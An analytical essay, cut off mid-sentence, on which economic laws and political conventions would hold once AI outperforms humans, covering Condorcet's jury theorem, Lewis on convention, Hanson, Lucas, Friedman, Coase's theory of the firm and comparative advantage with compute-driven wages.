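# Economics and political theory when humans are no longer the most capable agents

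## What it would mean for AI to break a law of economics or a political convention

Almost all work in economics, political theory and international law assumes that no other agent matches humans in ability. We can call this the assumption of human dominance. Scholars seldom state it, because they have had little reason to doubt it. Horses, looms and pocket calculators each outdo people at something, but none of them could run a firm or negotiate a treaty. The assumption would fail if engineers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. It would fail by a much wider margin if they built superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

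An economic law may be a definition, a proved result or a pattern in the data. Much of politics rests instead on conventions, which are rules that people keep because they expect others to keep them. What it would take for AI to "break" any of these depends on which kind it is. Some writers conclude that social science would stop working once humans are no longer the most capable agents. Others expect supply and demand to carry on much as before, with machines among the suppliers. Both groups tend to treat the laws of economics as if they all held or failed together, but some could fail while others still held.

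### Identities, theorems, regularities and conventions

An accounting identity is true by definition. National income, for instance, equals wages plus everything else (profits, rent, interest). So the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, and the share of everything else must add up to one. If machines took over all the work, the labour share would fall to zero, the other share would rise to one, and the identity would still hold. No event could falsify it, so nobody can forecast anything from it. The fact that all output is somebody's income is therefore no reason for comfort, because it doesn't determine who receives that income.

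A theorem has the form "if these premises hold, this conclusion follows". Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is an example from political theory. Its premises are that an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, that each has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of being right, and that they err independently. Its conclusion is that the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and that its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, that probability is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 1,001 voters, it is almost 1.

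Suppose every voter now has the same AI adviser, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Each voter becomes more accurate by deferring to it, but if they all defer, they all make the same mistakes, and the majority of 1,001 is right only 90 per cent of the time, which is worse than before. The proof is still valid, but its premise that voters err independently no longer holds. Electorates used to have some independence without arranging for it, as long as no single adviser was so much better than everyone else that it made sense for all voters to defer to it. Losing a premise doesn't always make the outcome worse, since with only three voters, deferring raises the majority's accuracy from 64.8 to 90 per cent. The premises of the theorem of comparative advantage (two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything) need the same sort of check.

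Observed regularities have less support, and they break when the pattern stops. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, relies on two in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum: world output doubles about every 15 years, and rich countries pay out about two thirds of their income directly as wages. Both are supported by the historical record but not by proof, and the growth rate has changed before. Hanson uses estimates from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, which show output doubling only about every 900 years for most of the last seven millennia, then speeding up to its modern pace within a few centuries. An economist in 1600 could have extrapolated from thousands of years of steady data and been badly wrong about what came next.

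Conventions take longer to explain. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions:

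1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person wants everyone to conform, provided that all but one (at least) already do.
5. Some incompatible regularity would have served, in the sense that people would have wanted everyone to conform to that one on the same proviso.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right meets these conditions. Driving on the left would have worked just as well, but once everyone else keeps right, a driver who keeps left will hit somebody, so the rule needs few police. David Hume, whose account Lewis built on, thought that property, promises and government rested on conventions too.

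People can keep coordinating after their convention has ended, as a small example shows. Two friends, A and B, want to dine together, at Luigi's or at Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. If they usually go to Luigi's, neither gains by going elsewhere alone. Now suppose that B no longer needs the company, and that an evening at Fabio's is worth 1.5 to him whether or not A comes. B goes to Fabio's, and A follows, because A would get 1 there and 0 alone at Luigi's. They still meet every week, and an onlooker would see a settled custom. But it is no longer a convention by Lewis's definition, because Luigi's is no longer a real alternative. B would not go there even if A did. Cooperation between people and a much more capable agent could survive in this form, with the choice no longer arbitrary and one side setting the terms, or it could lapse.

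Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and two of the objections matter for politics. One is Robert Sugden's, that a convention doesn't have to solve a coordination problem. His example is the property rule that whoever holds a thing defends it and everyone else leaves it alone. The holder wants others to yield, not to be as stubborn as he is. People still follow the rule as long as a challenger would lose more by fighting than by yielding. This case fits a looser definition, in which a convention is any rule that people or states keep because each expects the others to keep it. The looser definition also fits treaties and constitutions better than Lewis's does, because the parties to them have conflicting interests.

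Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis's account of convention leaves out the idea that people ought to conform. People reproach those who flout a convention, and this helps get others to conform. Lewis partly answered this objection by arguing that conventions tend to become norms because others expect and want conformity. But reproach only works on agents who mind it. Whether an AI system would mind it, or behave as if it did, depends on how its developers built it.

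In the remaining case, a law's key word no longer refers to anything distinct. The obvious candidate is "labour". In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines cheap software copies of human brains, which he calls ems, doing most of the world's work, and he concludes that the fraction of income going to wages rises. In the IEEE Spectrum article, about much the same world, he had concluded that human labour would no longer earn most income. The two conclusions are consistent because the first counts ems' wages and the second counts only those of flesh-and-blood people. Whether labour's share of income rises or collapses therefore depends on who counts as a worker. That question can't be settled with past statistics, because every worker in them was human.

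No event can falsify an identity while people keep the definitions behind it, but people sometimes have good reason to change those definitions. Hilary Putnam's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates it, is the equation of kinetic energy with ½*mv*², which began as a stipulated definition in Newtonian mechanics and is false in Einstein's.

### The claim that our models would fail

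The idea that theory fails past a certain point of technical progress is usually traced to John von Neumann, the mathematician who did much to create game theory. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), in which Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark was not about thinking machines or the failure of theories. A passage on the next page is more relevant. Von Neumann had forecast the Second World War very well, but then thought another calamity was extremely likely soon after it, which never came. Ulam suspected that an "over-formalized game theory approach" was the reason. His comment is a warning against trusting theory too far, and it concerns a world in which all the agents were human.

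The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), defining it as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would then need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This argument is about how fast machines would improve and does not cover what an economist could still work out afterwards.

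Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew the stronger conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years (he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030) and called its arrival "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argues mostly by analogy. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines would run the experiments faster still, and would be as different from us as we are from animals. The difference would go beyond speed, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight. Vinge adds that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly had begun to meet "an opaque wall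 across the future".

This is weak support for discarding every model, and Vinge himself keeps several. He argues from ordinary competition that no ban on such machines could hold, because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that whoever forbids it only lets someone else get there first. He also expects that human-level automation would still have plenty of niches after the change.

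Five years later, in the email discussion *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) made the more modest claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998) replied that it was hard to object much to that, and that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. Finney (1998) remarked that ants can predict some of what humans do.

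The modest claim is plausible, and it matters more for some kinds of statement than for others. Identities and proofs hold even if people understand the agents poorly. But people would find it harder to check whether a theorem's premises hold, and they would have no assurance that any past trend will continue. Conventions may be affected most, because Lewis's conditions require each party to know what the others want and expect, and people might not know that about an agent they could not understand.

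### Hanson's defence of ordinary economics

Hanson, by contrast, has spent much of his career betting that standard theories will still hold. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he described his book *The Age of Em* as an attempt to show that one can study the future "by just consistently applying standard theories". In it, he assumes that brain emulations are cheap, leaves other things as they are, and repeatedly applies textbook results from economics and other sciences until a detailed picture emerges.

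The shorter version in IEEE Spectrum gives an example of such reasoning. Most tasks in an economy are complements, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. On any single task, however, people and machines are substitutes. Hanson pictures the tasks as a landscape, with those that most favour humans on high ground, and machines as a rising sea. As the sea rises, people lose the flooded tasks, and the tasks still on dry land gain in value. So far the gain has outweighed the loss. But if the land contains a wide plateau, meaning a great many jobs at which machines are almost good enough, a small further rise would flood it all at once. Growth would speed up sharply, because factories can make machine workers much faster than families can raise and educate children. Human wages might rise for any tasks still above water, such as personal service to the rich. If no such tasks remained,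 most people could not live on their wages.

This argument requires only that machines do most important mental tasks as well as people do, at low cost. It does not depend on how far they exceed human ability, so Hanson can leave out Vinge's incomprehensible minds. To that extent his reply succeeds in showing that drastic change alone does not put an economy beyond analysis. His numbers are less trustworthy than his mechanism, partly because he extrapolates from only two earlier jumps in growth, of roughly 60-fold and 250-fold. He concludes that the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month, but dividing a doubling time of fifteen years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks.

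A larger gap in the reply is that Hanson's agents are people on unusual hardware, so theories about people unsurprisingly apply to them. An em has the mental habits of the person it copies, and Hanson assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise it beyond a few tweaks. Today's leading AI systems are trained models, not copied brains. His reasoning about costs and substitution still transfers to them, but his conclusions about em work habits, families or politics don't without further argument.

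A reviewer on Econlib (2016) also objects to the details, arguing that everything depends on which people get copied and that no standard theory covers this. If investors chose the most robot-like people and treated the copies as slaves, the reviewer says, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson does argue that investors would copy whoever was most productive, and he holds that his main economic conclusions would be much the same whether the copies were slaves or free. That seems right for the price of labour, but it is much less convincing for the book's claims about the ems' religion, temperament and marriages.

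### How far AI had come by late 2026

AI's most striking recent gains have been in mathematics and programming, and in November 2026 Hanson himself doubted that they would spread quickly. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he noted a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that the developer Anthropic had roughly doubled the rate at which it improves on key metrics. He was cautious about accepting such gains, but mainly argued that even real ones need not carry over to most jobs. A country would not get rich by training its people in mathematics and selling mathematical advice to the world. If clever people mostly have better brain hardware, and not a few general tricks for learning, then machines that excel at mathematics must still learn other work piece by piece, which Hanson expects to take decades. As evidence he cited slow progress in most other occupations, a plateau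 in AI firms' revenue, and the total pay of programmers, which has not noticeably risen. The revenue claim is hard to reconcile with *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026), though the Axios report relies on unnamed sources. The point about pay assumes that demand for software grows more than in proportion as software gets cheaper. One reader replied that firms had not yet been through a single annual hiring round since the benefits of coding agents became obvious. Another thought that slow human institutions were the real bottleneck, in which case weak productivity figures are a poor measure of what the machines can do. If Hanson is right, the assumption of human dominance will fail one occupation at a time, and the premises of a law about wages could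 fail for programmers decades before they fail for nurses.

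## How to find the assumptions about humans in a theory

The British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics in 1932 as the study of "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". The word "human" is an obvious assumption, but the definition would lose little without it, because an AI system with its own goals and limited computing power would also have to choose between uses for scarce means. Less obviously, the definition also assumes that the ends are given. Robbins left it to other disciplines to explain where people's wants come from. This usually worked because wants changed slowly and mostly for reasons outside the market under study. An economist who only deleted "human" from the definition would still be relying on human wants changing in this way.

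To catch assumptions of this kind, one can take a theory through five steps:

1. Write the claim as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding premises until the conclusion follows.
2. Ask what each premise requires of the agents in the theory.
3. Where a highly capable AI system might not meet the requirement, replace the premise with one that might hold instead.
4. Work out the conclusion again, changing one premise at a time and then several together. Set aside any premise that makes no difference either way.
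5. Test the new conclusion on whatever evidence exists, and state it along with the premises it needs.

Step 2 is the hard one, because people seldom write down what has been true of every agent they ever met. Five questions bring most of it out:

- What can the agents do, and what can't they do? Limits matter as much as skills. Some theories only work because people get tired, or can't check one another's work.
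- How fast can new agents appear? A worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. A firm with spare compute can start another copy of an AI system almost at once.
- Where does one agent end and another begin? Ten thousand copies of one system might be ten thousand competitors or a single one, just as voters who all defer to the same adviser amount to one voter in Condorcet's jury theorem.
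- Where do the agents' wants come from, and can anyone else in the theory change them?
- Who enforces the rules, and could they enforce them against an agent far more capable than they are?

### Two inventories from 2026

Two writers published lists of endangered assumptions in 2026, and the lists overlap less than one might expect. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, put his on the internet forum LessWrong. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, complains that economists who write about the world after AGI adjust the parameters of their models and leave the structure alone. In his view, the hard part of economic modelling is choosing a handful of quantities to stand for a very complicated world. The mathematics that comes afterwards is usually right, so a critic should look at the concepts. He picks out six:

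1. Consumption. Only humans consume, and profits matter because people eventually spend them.
2. Preferences. People's wants are fairly stable and fairly self-interested.
3. Property rights. Somebody enforces them. In practice, much property is an entry in a database that a state or company runs, and it is only worth something while the state is able and willing to back it.
4. The boundaries of firms. Markets and hierarchies both cost something to use, and the balance between the two costs determines how big firms get.
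5. Countable agents. Competitors are separate from one another, so an economist can count them.
6. Capital and labour. People make, own and trade capital. Labour is what humans do, and nobody can own it.

The other list comes from Andrew Leigh, a former economics professor who is now a minister in the Australian government. He presented it in Brisbane on 17 March 2026 in the Ted Evans Lecture, *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Leigh calls AI an "informational shock" as well as a boost to productivity. Economists use things they can observe to judge things they can't, such as a degree to judge a person's skill, and he thinks AI is weakening many of these links. In each of the eight fields he covers, he expects scarcity to shift to something else.

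| Field | Usual assumption | What becomes scarce instead |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology raises productivity across the board | The tasks that are hardest to automate |
| Wages | Cognitive skill is scarce, and schooling measures it | Judgement under uncertainty |
| Human capital | Anyone who can do a task has learned it | Trustworthy measures of what people can do |
| Contracts | Incentives keep delegates in line | Accurate statements of what the delegator wants |
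| Expertise | Information is scarce and comes with judgement attached | People who will take responsibility |
| Welfare | Choices reveal stable preferences | Reliable evidence of what is good for people |
| Innovation | Valuable ideas are scarce | The capacity to choose among ideas |
| Trade | A country's exports reflect the resources it has at home | Institutions that combine people and AI well |

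Leigh mostly treats AI as a tool that people use, and one that makes economic signals harder to read. His clearest example is the student essay, which used to show roughly what a student had learned because students could hardly write a good one otherwise. Now they can paste the question into a chatbot. But universities can go back to supervised exams, as many are doing, and then economists have a usable measure of skill again. Better measurement would also help with several of his other cases.

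Data would not help much in Kulveit's case, because he treats AI as a possible agent. Suppose AI systems learn, make decisions and invent things, as workers do, but companies manufacture and own them, as they do machines. An economist could have perfect data on all this and still not know whether to classify the systems as capital or labour.

Leigh and Kulveit worry about different theories. If AI is a tool, the theory of human capital is at serious risk, but the theory of property is fairly safe because a tool does not contest its owner's title. Leigh doesn't list property. If AI is an agent that does most of the work, what students have learned matters much less to output, and who can hold on to property becomes a pressing question. Welfare economics is at risk on both views, for different reasons. Leigh asks whose preferences we observe when someone chooses after a long talk with a chatbot.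 Kulveit shares that concern and adds that an AI system might own capital and spend it on ends of its own, which he would count as consumption.

Leigh comes nearest to treating AI as an agent when he discusses contracts. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have different aims. Much of contract theory deals with human agents who slack off when nobody is looking. Leigh argues that software doesn't slack off, so the main difficulty is no longer motivating the agent but telling it precisely what one wants. This is right as long as the software has no aims beyond its instructions. If it has other aims, the conflict of interest returns, and now the agent may understand the business far better than the principal does.

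Several entries in the table's right-hand column would not stay scarce for long either, because an AGI could by definition exercise judgement and choose among ideas as well as people can. Responsibility is an exception. The law requires a human signature on audits, so those signatures would stay scarce for as long as somebody enforced that law. Leigh's list therefore suits AI that is still some way short of AGI, and Kulveit's suits later AI. If Hanson is right that machines will take over one occupation at a time, economists will need both lists at once.

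Even for present-day AI, the evidence on Leigh's list is uneven. On trade, he notes that India accounted for 16.5 per cent of ChatGPT's visitors in February 2026, though it produces only 3 to 4 per cent of world output, and infers that access to expertise is spreading beyond rich countries. But India also has more than a sixth of the world's people, so its share of visits may only reflect its population. The figure also doesn't measure what the visitors produced.

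### The Lucas critique and Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

An economist might hope to avoid looking for these assumptions by building theories only on things that don't change, or by checking a theory's predictions and ignoring its assumptions. Both ideas have a long history in economics.

The search for things that don't change owes much to Robert Lucas, an American macroeconomist. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), attacked the large statistical models with which economists compared government policies. He wrote such a model as

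*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the state of the economy in period *t*, *x*ₜ stands for policies and other outside forces, *ε*ₜ is a random shock, and *θ* is a set of numbers economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they changed *x* and held *θ* fixed. Lucas objected that *θ* reflects how people make decisions, which depends on what they expect the government to do. A lasting change of policy will therefore also change *θ*.

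Consumer spending was one of Lucas's examples. People who get an extra dollar spend more of it if they expect the extra income to last. Lucas's equation for consumption implies that an extra dollar this year raises spending this year by *k*(1 − *βλ*) dollars. Here *k* is the fraction of lasting income that people spend, and *β*, the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar received next period, between 0 and 1. The term *λ* is near 1 if changes in income have mostly been temporary and near 0 if they have mostly lasted. If *k* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.95, the extra spending is about 5 cents when changes are temporary and about 90 cents when they last. An economist who measured the 5 cents when income changes were mostly temporary, and used it to forecast the effect of a permanent tax cut, would underestimate the extra spending by a factor of almost twenty.

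Macroeconomists responded by building models that derive people's behaviour from tastes and technology, which they assumed would stay the same when policy changed. This remedy fails if AI makes tastes and technology depend on policy too. People who take daily advice from AI systems may come to want different things, depending on how developers build those systems and how governments regulate them. In a footnote, Lucas treated technological change as random drift, separate from the adaptation that worried him. But if AI systems do much of the research, a tax on compute changes the pace of invention.

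One can try to model how technology itself develops, as growth economists already do, and this may work. Modeling how tastes develop is harder, because it would require stable facts about AI systems that their developers replace every few months. Lucas also thought that people usually adapt slowly, which helped explain why forecasters who kept adjusting their models to recent data did well in the short run. AI agents could adapt to a new policy on the day a government announced it, and forecasters would then lose even that advantage.

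Milton Friedman argued in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if a theory predicts well what it is meant to predict, so economists can check its predictions and ignore its assumptions. The leaves on a tree are spread out as if each one were seeking the most sunlight, although leaves don't seek anything. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Similarly, firms behave as if they were maximising profits, because those that stray too far from doing so go out of business.

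This argument counts in favour of Hanson's approach. If the theory of supply and demand correctly predicts prices in a market full of AI agents, it doesn't matter that its inventors had people in mind. But economists can only apply Friedman's test to predictions they can check, and no economy has ever contained AGI. Friedman accepted that a theory only works under certain conditions. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum is accurate enough for a ball dropped from a roof and useless for a feather, but people know this because they have dropped both. An existing theory might be accurate for an economy run by AGI, as the formula is for the ball, or useless, as it is for the feather. Past success doesn't settle the matter either because, as Lucas argued, a model can forecast well for years and still mislead about the effects of a change in the rules. Until economists have results to check,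 they can judge a theory by little except whether its assumptions are true.

### A worked example: the size of firms

Ronald Coase, a British economist, took assumptions more seriously than Friedman did. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, opens by complaining that economists often fail to state theirs. He then quotes two questions from his colleague Joan Robinson: are the assumptions tractable, and do they correspond with the real world? His own puzzle was why firms exist. Economists held that prices direct workers and materials to where they are most useful. But a workman who moves from one department of a factory to another does so because his boss tells him to, whatever has happened to prices. One can set out Coase's explanation like this:

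1. Using a market costs something. Buyers must find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and they often can't say far in advance exactly what they will need.
2. In a firm, one contract replaces many. In return for pay, a worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits.
3. Organising things inside the firm also costs something, and each addition costs more than the last. Managers make worse use of resources as they take on more, and large firms may have to pay more for what they use.
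4. Business owners keep experimenting and choose whichever method is cheaper.

The conclusion is that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Suppose each transaction costs $10 to carry out on the market, while a firm pays 10 cents to organise its first transaction internally, 20 cents for its second, and so on. The firm will take on 100 transactions. If the market cost falls to $2, the firm will take on only 20.

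Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), give reasons to expect such a fall. They study AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on behalf of people. Most of the cost of using markets comes from human labour, such as comparing prices, drafting contracts and checking that the other side has kept its word, and they expect AI agents to do this work very cheaply. They predict large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy from others, but don't predict the direction. Leigh draws on their work and suggests that some activities may move from firms to markets.

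The question about abilities also applies to managers, since premise 3 depends on managers who can only attend to so much at once. Suppose that with AI managers, the cost rises by 1 cent per transaction instead of 10. With the market cost at $2, the firm now takes on 200 transactions and is twice its original size, whereas cheaper markets alone would have cut it to a fifth of its original size. Coase observes in a footnote that most inventions change both kinds of cost, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing. Anyone who considers AI's effect on markets but not on management can therefore get the direction of the change in firm size wrong.

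Copying makes the omission more serious. An overloaded human manager has to find, train and supervise another one. Shahidi and colleagues use the negligible cost of copying software to explain why AI agents will be cheap to hire, but it also affects the cost of management. Coase asked why one big firm doesn't carry on all production. A large part of his answer was that management gets worse as a firm grows, though he couldn't say whether this mattered more than the rising price of inputs. If management by copies hardly gets worse as a firm grows, much of the limit on firm size disappears. Some limit could remain, because copies would have to communicate with one another and might all make the same mistake.

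The word "firm" becomes less clear when we ask where one agent ends and another begins. To check his definition, Coase compared it with the legal relation between master and servant, in which the master may say what work to do, when and how. Suppose one owner runs thousands of copies of an AI system and has them bid against each other for tasks. The copies take orders like employees but also respond to prices like traders. They also sign no employment contract, which for human workers takes the place of many separate contracts. An employment contract with no limits on the employer's powers would be voluntary slavery, which Coase noted the law would not enforce. Software owners face no such rule, so AI makes direction inside the firm cheaper in this respect too.

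Premise 3 involves an assumption about what people want. Coase mentions the view that large firms must pay more for talent because people like to run their own small business. According to Shahidi and colleagues, AI agents get no satisfaction from pay. If they also have no taste for independence, a large firm can hire them on the same terms as a small one. If they had aims of their own, they would need supervision, and the cost of managing them would rise again.

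The question about enforcement casts doubt on premise 1 because markets could become more expensive to use. Anyone harmed in a deal needs someone to hold responsible, and Shahidi and colleagues say the law on this is unsettled. They also expect cheap agents to flood employers with job applications, and sellers to find new ways of hiding their prices. One reader of Kulveit's post thought that easier scams would raise the cost of using markets overall. Taxes can also favor firms over markets. Coase pointed out that a sales tax encourages firms to grow because it falls on trade between firms but not on the same work done inside one.

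The rule that a firm stops growing when the two costs are equal still holds, because it follows from owners choosing the cheaper method. The prediction that AI will shrink firms needs a further premise about the cost of management. In the slides for *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about their assumptions: humans will still have wants, will use markets to satisfy some of them, and will do so as efficiently as they can. The paper also sets superintelligence aside in a footnote. These assumptions are enough for a study of how people will shop and look for jobs, but not for a forecast about firms, because they don't cover managers.

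### Assumptions that make no difference

A list can also include assumptions that the theory does not make. The first item on Kulveit's list, that only humans consume, is irrelevant to Coase's theory. If AI systems bought half of what firms produce, owners would still compare the cost of organising a transaction inside the firm with the cost of carrying it out on the market.

A commenter on the post made a broader objection of this kind. He had hoped for clear examples of models whose conclusions fail, and he doubted that AI consumers or changeable preferences would undercut the models that predict explosive growth or a shrinking labour share. He seems to be right about consumers. Restrepo (2025), for example, assumes that compute can do all economically valuable work and derives a labour share that falls towards zero. This conclusion is about who gets paid for producing things, so it stays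 the same whoever buys them. But a conclusion that ordinary people will be richer would depend heavily on whether humans or AI systems did the consuming.

The objection goes a little too far on preferences. Other commenters pointed out that artists still pay live models, although photographs are cheap. If customers specifically want a human being, compute can't supply what they want, and Restrepo's premise fails for that part of the economy. So his conclusion does depend on tastes, at least on how much people will keep paying to have a human do the work.

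Kulveit replied that he hadn't wanted to pick apart individual works. But he named two, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at about one in a thousand for the first and one in a hundred for the second, and didn't explain how he got either number. An unlikely assumption weakens a conclusion only if the conclusion depends on it, and to show that these conclusions do, he would have to examine each argument in detail.

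## Wages and comparative advantage when workers can be copied

The theorem of comparative advantage implies that people could still find work even if machines outdid them at every job. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if she can do it at a lower opportunity cost than others, meaning that she gives up less of value to do it. A person who is worse than a machine at everything will still almost always have a comparative advantage in something, and both sides can gain if she specialises in it and trades. Economists often cite the theorem to reassure people about AI, but it covers only who should do which job, not how much the job pays.

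### A worked example

Suppose that in an hour a person can produce 0.1 units of research or clean one room, while a machine can produce 10 units of research or clean 20 rooms. The machine is a hundred times better at research and twenty times better at cleaning. In the time it takes to clean a room, the machine could produce half a unit of research, whereas the person could produce only a tenth of a unit. So the person has the comparative advantage in cleaning. If she charges 0.3 units of research per room, she gets three times as much research for an hour of cleaning as she could have produced herself. The machine's owner gives up 0.3 units per room instead of 0.5. Any price between 0.1 and 0.5 leaves them both better off.

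The price of a machine-hour limits her wage in dollars. An hour of her cleaning replaces three minutes of machine time, so no employer will pay her more than a twentieth of that price for it. The price depends on whether anyone can build more machines.

| | Anyone can add machine-hours at $2 | Machine-hours are fixed in number and worth $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of research | $0.20 | $200 |
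| What a person earns from an hour of research | $0.02 | $20 |
| The most she can earn from an hour of cleaning | $0.10 | $100 |

The theorem holds in both columns, since the person does best by cleaning and both sides gain from the trade. The difference between ten cents and $100 comes entirely from the scarcity of compute.

The ten-cent worker can buy the same one clean room or half a unit of research with her wage as the other worker can, because those prices follow the price of a machine-hour. She is worse off when she buys things whose prices don't follow it, such as land and goods that need a lot of land. How well off she is therefore also depends on whether food and housing would get cheaper along with compute.

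### From Ricardo to Hanson

The British economist David Ricardo made the theorem of comparative advantage famous in 1817 with an example in which England and Portugal both gain from trade, even though Portugal needs fewer workers to make either wine or cloth. He said this result depends on capital and workers staying in their own countries. If they could move freely, he wrote, it would be better to make both goods in Portugal. Investors who can add machine-hours at will are in much the same position, because they can keep expanding the more productive workforce.

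In 1821, Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he withdrew his earlier opinion that machines benefit every class and argued that they can harm workers. He imagines a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on labour and ends the year with goods worth £15,000, of which £2,000 is profit. One year, the capitalist has half his workers build a machine, and he ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual profit, he has only £5,500 left to spend on labour, so many of his workers lose their income while his own is unchanged. Ricardo thought that later saving would often make up for this, and he opposed discouraging machinery because doing so would send capital abroad.

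Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, was more optimistic. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He still expected full employment, because people would move to the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. He also expected wages to rise. Savers could supply more capital, but nobody could quickly supply more workers, so workers would get most of the gains. This argument works for looms and tractors but fails for the machines Simon predicted, because a machine that can do any work a man can do adds to the supply of workers.

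In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had on farms when tractors arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960, although the animals could pull as well as before. The economic historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. The comparison is a fair warning about wages but a poorer guide to how people would live, because people, unlike horses, can own shares and vote.

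Hanson's argument about complements and substitutes, which combines the hopeful and gloomy stories, goes back to a 2001 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". In his model, wages rise at first, but once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

### Smith and Barnett on the scarcity of compute

The best-known recent case for optimism is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). Smith grants that AI may become better than people at everything. In his example, a given amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. It still makes sense for the human doctor to see the patient, because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

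Many readers objected that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replied that abundance could never make it irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using it keeps rising "without limit". But the opportunity cost of a machine-hour is the value of the best use that is still unfilled. Builders will keep adding machines, filling the most valuable uses first, until another machine-hour would earn no more than it costs to supply. If it costs $2, its opportunity cost is also $2, however rich society has become. Growing demand raises the price permanently only if something limits the supply.

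Steve Newman's reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, argues that the simplifying assumptions behind comparative advantage no longer hold once AI is strong enough. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a LessWrong post, adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of today's wages.

Smith's original essay said that people will keep well-paid jobs if something limits AI without also limiting people, and he stressed this condition when he reposted the essay two years later. Compute could be such a limit, since human brains don't use any. Energy is not, because people need it too, and the owners of AI might outbid them for it. He explains the decline of horses in the same way. Their feed had become cheaper, but city land and their keepers' time had better uses. Smith now presents the essay as an argument for laws that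 stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

He cites Rock's Law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that compute will stay scarce for reasons specific to compute. But newer factories also make far more powerful chips, so computation doesn't have to become more expensive when factories do. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of the research organisation's work, includes a September 2026 estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the price of machine-hours fell that fast, a wage ceiling of $100 would drop below ten cents within three years. However, the estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and nobody knows whether cleaning robots will get cheaper nearly as fast.

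Compute for the best models is still scarce relative to the human workforce. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier AI agents at once. Even working around the clock, they would supply the hours of at most about 700 million full-time workers, and the world has more than 3 billion workers. With efficient open models, though, the same chips could run billions of agents. Smith's condition may therefore hold for some years and fail later.

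Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks that it will probably fail. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for national output:

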